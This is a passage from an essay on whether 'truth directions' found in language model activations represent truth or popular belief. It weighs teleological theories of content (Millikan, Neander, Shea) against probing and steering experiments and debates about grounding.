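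When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions, the models usually preferred the false answer. They did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Krestnikov concludes that these models fail to filter out consistent or learnable errors, not falsehoods in general.

A popular falsehood resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because people who repeat it give the same wrong answer. Krestnikov's models could learn only from how many texts gave each answer, and a model trained that way would have no reason to prefer "months" to "seconds" for a goldfish's memory unless more texts said "months". Ordinary training text also covers fish, experiments and careless writers, which might help a model favor the true answer. Krestnikov measured the probabilities of answers and didn't look for a truth direction. Fitting probes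 to models like Krestnikov's would show whether a direction that forms among equally common truths and consistent errors is active on both.

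## What the model uses the direction for

On statistical theories and Fodor's theory, a state's content depends on what produces it. The experiments with planted claims suit that approach, because researchers change the texts and record what makes the direction fire. On other theories, content depends on what happens after a state occurs, so the content of a truth direction depends on how the rest of the model uses the activation and on whether training kept the direction because of that use.

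The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories teleological, because they rely on functions. A heart always thumps when it pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping, not thumping, helped animals survive. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. If representing something is also a function, a state can fail to perform it, and that failure is misrepresentation. Dretske's 1988 theory is also teleological.

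Training shapes a model roughly as natural selection shaped the heart. Each update strengthens whatever made the right token or the rewarded answer more probable. To find a truth direction's function, we have to ask which property of statements explains why training kept the direction.

### Counting what training rewarded

The direction in the earlier worked example fired on 530 of 1,000 statements and correlated better with "true or widely believed" than with "true". Suppose a model asserts every statement on which this direction fires. During post-training, it gains a point for each assertion that graders accept and loses one for each they reject. Its score depends on whether the graders check the facts or go by common belief.

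| Kind of statement | Firings | Points if graders check the facts | Points if graders go by common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular truths | 380 | +380 | +380 |
| Little-believed truths | 60 | +60 | −60 |
| Popular falsehoods | 70 | −70 | +70 |
| Little-believed falsehoods | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | 530 | +350 | +370 |

The direction fires on the same 530 statements under both ways of grading. Both totals are well above zero, so training would strengthen the model's reliance on the direction in both cases, but for different reasons. When graders check the facts, the model loses 70 points on popular falsehoods. It comes to rely on the direction despite those firings, so "true or widely believed" is a poor explanation of why it does. When graders go by common belief, the model gains points on popular falsehoods and loses them on little-believed truths, so "widely believed" is the better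 explanation.

The method still works if no popular falsehood ever comes up. If the model asserted only the popular truths and the little-believed falsehoods, it would earn 360 points from either kind of grader. Truth and popularity would go together as a heart's pumping and thumping do, and every statistic would be the same for both. But graders who checked the facts would still have been rewarding truth, since they would have taken a point away for a popular claim that was false. Functions can therefore distinguish two contents that covariation can't.

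The answer is only as reliable as the check, and reference works can be wrong, as they were about the number of human chromosomes before 1956. Programming tasks come closer to rewarding truth itself, because running a program shows whether it works, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

### Producers, consumers and the frog

Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. Similarly, snapping at a small dark thing fed a frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state therefore means "frog food".

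On Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail splash can mean danger even if it is unreliable, as long as danger was present often enough for diving to be useful. This removes a problem that popular falsehoods posed for Dretske, who required a state to indicate its content without exception during learning. A direction could likewise mean "true" even if it fired on thousands of popular falsehoods during training, as long as the layers that used it succeeded because the other claims it fired on were true.

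Karen Neander asks instead what the system that produces the state evolved to respond to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It doesn't respond to nutrition, and evolution can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So the state means something like "small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at an inedible, dark, moving speck has represented it correctly. Frogs with a damaged thalamus do make mistakes on this theory, because they try to catch large things such as an experimenter's hand.

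The same disagreement arises over the small transformer trained on an artificial language. The part of the network that produces its truth signal responds when the text matches what the model has memorised, so Neander's approach suggests the content "this is the usual claim". The part that uses the signal predicts better when the next claim is also the usual one, so Millikan's approach suggests the content "this text can be relied on".

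Under Neander's rule for chains of causes, a state represents a chair, rather than the light from it, if evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the chair. For a language model, the rule gives different results at different stages of training. In the original training on text, responding to facts helps only if the texts reflect them, so responding to texts is not a means to anything further. When graders check answers, what the texts say is useful as a guide to the facts, so the rule supports "true" as what the direction represents.

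Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's theory with a story about creatures called the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, and climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. Pietroski objects that the kimu may know nothing about snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

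A truth direction could be in the kimu's position. Suppose it responded only to careful wording, and this helped a model answer accurately because careful writers are usually right. On Millikan's theory the direction could mean "true", even though the model would treat any carefully worded falsehood as true. Neander's theory gives the more natural result that it means "carefully worded", but then its response to a carefully worded falsehood is not an error.

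The idea of function doesn't settle such disputes by itself. In one of Neander's examples, a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope then takes up more oxygen, which lets it reach higher ground with richer pasture, and its health improves as a result. Evolution favoured the gene for all of these effects. The frog's detector also helped through a series of steps, in which it responded to a dark speck and the frog then caught and digested it. We need a further reason to choose one of these steps as the content.

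Nicholas Shea's theory suits language models better in one respect, because it doesn't require a biological past. Landau and Keren explain this using Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no history, so a theory based on evolution gives his states no content. Shea accepts that they have none at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and settles into patterns that work. Training gives a language model feedback of this kind.

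On this approach, we identify a task and ask what must be true of an internal state for it to explain success at the task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to some models of route-planning, rats use this pattern to find short routes. If so, the routes work because the pattern matches the layout of the real places.

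The same paper warns that a model's states may match something in the world only because they match something else that explains the model's success more directly. For a model whose only task is to predict text, an obvious candidate is the consensus in its training text.

### Pushing activations along the direction

All of these theories require the model to use the direction. A probe can't show that it does, because a probe can read information that no later layer uses. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations and seeing how its output changes.

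In a classic 2023 study, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations for false statements along a truth direction, which made the model more likely to call those statements true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that the difference-of-means direction increased this probability more than the directions from the fitted probes did. The probes also generalised well across datasets, so a direction's accuracy as a classifier is not a good measure of how much the model uses it.

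Steering has the same blind spot as probing. In the earlier algebra, the usual statements gave the blend $\theta = 2(u+v)$ of a truth arrow $u$ and a popularity arrow $v$. Suppose that the two arrows are at right angles. If the model's verdict depends only on the truth arrow, adding $\alpha\theta$ to the activation moves the verdict by

$$\alpha\,\theta \cdot u = 2\alpha|u|^2.$$

If the verdict depends only on the popularity arrow, the same push moves it by $2\alpha|v|^2$. Both numbers are positive, so the push makes the model more likely to answer "true" whichever feature it uses.

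Researchers could separate the truth arrow $u$ from the popularity arrow $v$ by using other kinds of statement. Subtracting the average activation for unpopular falsehoods from the average for unpopular truths gives $2u$, because popularity is the same in both groups. Subtracting the average for unpopular truths from the average for popular truths gives $2v$. They could then shift the model's activations along each arrow and ask it whether a claim is true and whether most people believe it. If the model uses the truth arrow to represent truth, shifting along that arrow should change its answer about truth but not its answer about popularity.

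A push along a direction might also change an answer's tone without changing any fact in it. This is a particular risk with a direction fitted on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues suspected that theirs separated cautious answers from overconfident ones. If pushing along such a direction only made a model hedge more, the direction's function would be stylistic, however well it picked out the true answers.

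Ying and colleagues' general direction is accurate on every dataset, but it fails to improve the model's answers. On a functional theory, that failure matters more than the accuracy. If no later layer uses the direction, it has no function in the model and represents nothing there, although researchers can still use it as an instrument.

### From premises to conclusions

*Truth-value judgment in language models* tests whether a model uses the direction in its own reasoning. The researchers gave models a school science question, some premises, and an answer to judge. One question asked when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during its winter. The researchers labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the text and used a truth direction to read off the probability that the answer was right.

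The direction responded to the premises even when the researchers had fitted it on questions without premises. In Llama-2-7B, a difference-of-means direction at layer 19 gave these average probabilities.

| Label on the premises | Answer that follows from them | Answer that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Irrelevant text also had a large effect. On average, unrelated premises moved the probability about 79% as far as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved it about 68% as far. These figures fell to 61% and 51% for a direction fitted on questions with premises, which is still a large effect.

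The researchers then took premises labelled "correct" and pushed their activations in Llama-2-13B towards the false side of the direction at layers 8 to 14, by the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. The probability of answers that followed from the premises dropped by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that contradicted them rose. So the model seems to use the position of the premises along this direction to work out whether a conclusion holds.

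This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a change in the words "true" and "false", because it concerns a step in an inference. But the researchers measured the effect along the same direction they had pushed, so we don't know how much the model's written answers would have changed. They also found only a modest effect, and they describe the direction as only one of the things that carry information from premise to conclusion.

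When a text labels a true premise "incorrect", a model can follow either the label or its own assessment of the premise. The researchers compared OLMo-7B with a version further trained to follow instructions. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version was more inclined to go along with whatever the text asserted. If those layers use the direction in this way, the content that explains their behaviour is closer to "this claim is treated as true in this conversation" than to "this claim is true".

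### One direction with two functions

On a functional theory, the direction's content depends on the task, and a modern chatbot has learned several tasks. The table lists four of them and what each would imply for the sentence "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds".

| Task | What firing has to go with for the model to succeed | Suggested content | Is firing on the goldfish sentence an error? |
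|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | A text whose other claims are the usual ones | The kind of claim this text's source gets right | Only if writers who say this tend to be unreliable |
| Playing a character | A claim the character would accept | True according to the speaker | Not if the character believes it |
| Pleasing graders who rely on common belief | A claim the graders believe | What the graders accept | No |
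| Giving answers that graders check | A true claim | True | Yes |

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* similarly contrasts the original training on text with fine-tuning. The original training preserves whatever makes a continuation probable. Fine-tuning can select against false answers because they are inappropriate, so their falsity helps explain what it removed.

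The later function may replace the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which no longer have the function of flight although its ancestors' wings did. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a function. On that view, a direction that arose because it helped to predict text could come to mean "true" if post-training kept it because it made answers accurate. A direction that survived post-training only because nothing disturbed it would not acquire that meaning this way.

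The direction could also have both functions at once. Some later parts of the network might use the activation to predict how a writer will continue, while others use it to choose an answer. Since Millikan holds that a representation's content depends on what uses it, the activation could then mean "this writer is reliable" relative to the first use and "this is true" relative to the second. If the direction fired on a myth in an otherwise dependable encyclopedia, it would correctly represent the writer as reliable but misrepresent the myth as true.

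This arrangement would work less well wherever the two uses conflict. A model should predict text that agrees with a myth when it is reading a post by someone who believes it, but should reject the myth when answering a question about it. Training would therefore tend to separate the two signals. Poulis and colleagues found a nearly perpendicular direction when the prompt asked about correctness, which may be an example of this separation, although the angle alone doesn't prove it.

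A direct test would be to remove the direction from a model's activations and measure how well the model predicts posts that repeat myths and how accurately it answers questions about the same myths. Running this test before and after post-training would show whether the model's use of the direction had changed. If removing it harmed only the predictions before post-training and only the answers afterward, that would be good reason to say that the direction's content had changed too.

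Some philosophers define a part's function without reference to its history, as its contribution to an activity of the whole system that we want to explain. This fits how researchers study models, since they usually want to know how a component helps with a task now. But under this definition, a part that stops making its contribution also loses its function, so it is hard to say that it has malfunctioned. The definition also makes the direction's content depend on which of the four tasks we choose to explain.

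### Whether these functions reach the world

Even a direction with a clear function might be about only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that models can have states about the world beyond text. On their account, such a state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps indirectly, and must have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. The published version (2026) keeps both conditions.

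To show that a model can meet the condition about information, they compare it to a person who has never been near enriched uranium. That person's thoughts are still about uranium, because the person learned the word from others whose knowledge leads back to it. They argue that language models are a further link in this chain of testimony. They concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's reports.

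For the condition about history, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function that it serves by doing so. Raters in post-training often score answers for truthfulness, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such training gives a model the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces a false one. A model can have this function even if it often fails. Similarly, a prey animal's system for detecting predators has that function even though it often gives false alarms, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack.

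This is the best available argument that a truth direction means "true". But it applies first to the model's answers, and extends to the direction only if the direction helps make those answers accurate and training kept it for that reason. The steering experiments offer some support for the first condition. No comparable evidence supports the second, and the way the tuned version of OLMo accepted assertions counts somewhat against it.

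Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough for a model to represent the world. Othello-GPT, which was trained only on records of Othello moves, seems to have developed an internal representation of the board, because knowing the position is the most efficient way to predict legal moves. Arithmetic may be a similar case, since the equations people write are mostly correct and a model can't memorise them all. But on a topic like goldfish memory, a model can predict text well by learning what people write, even if it is false.

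Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that the problem is how a representation connects to things in the world, but doubts that models have solved it. Cojocariu argues that functional theories lose their force when models are selected for linguistic adequacy, and that a model's connection to the world derives from the people who rate its answers. The two kinds of grader in the points table illustrate this worry, because the model has no influence over whether they look things up.

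Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a person who has never seen uranium also borrows their connection to it from other people, and that the question is whether a state has content, not how it got it.

On this reply, the direction could be about something beyond text, but that could still be either truth or opinion. A model whose connection to the world comes from what people write also picks up their mistakes.

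Models that act in the world may depend less on raters. In a 2026 summary of their position, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots trained on images, language and movement, some of whose internal states survive training because they help to bring about a result in the world. Wojciech Kryszak replied that engineers also tune simple controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that it is one of degree, since they claim only that models have states with content, not that models understand anything.

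Landau and Keren set a standard for representation that measurements of activations alone can't meet, though they don't deny that models represent the world. They criticize the claim that large models develop similar internal structures because they are all converging on reality. Similar structures could also arise because they are useful for similar tasks, so finding truth directions in Llama, Gemma and Qwen doesn't show that the directions represent truth. To show that, researchers would have to identify the states that carry the content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace what later parts of the network do with them. For truth directions, researchers have made the most progress in identifying the states and have some evidence about later use. They know least about how the states contribute to success and failure, which would determine whether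 treating a popular falsehood as true counts as an error.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because its training is so unlike a human life. A truth direction might then mean something we have no ordinary word for, such as "a claim that the rest of this text can build on". That content would fit the premise experiment, the role-playing models and the marked claims in prompts. It would usually match truth in an encyclopedia and popular belief in a casual conversation, and would make the goldfish sentence correct in one text and mistaken in another.
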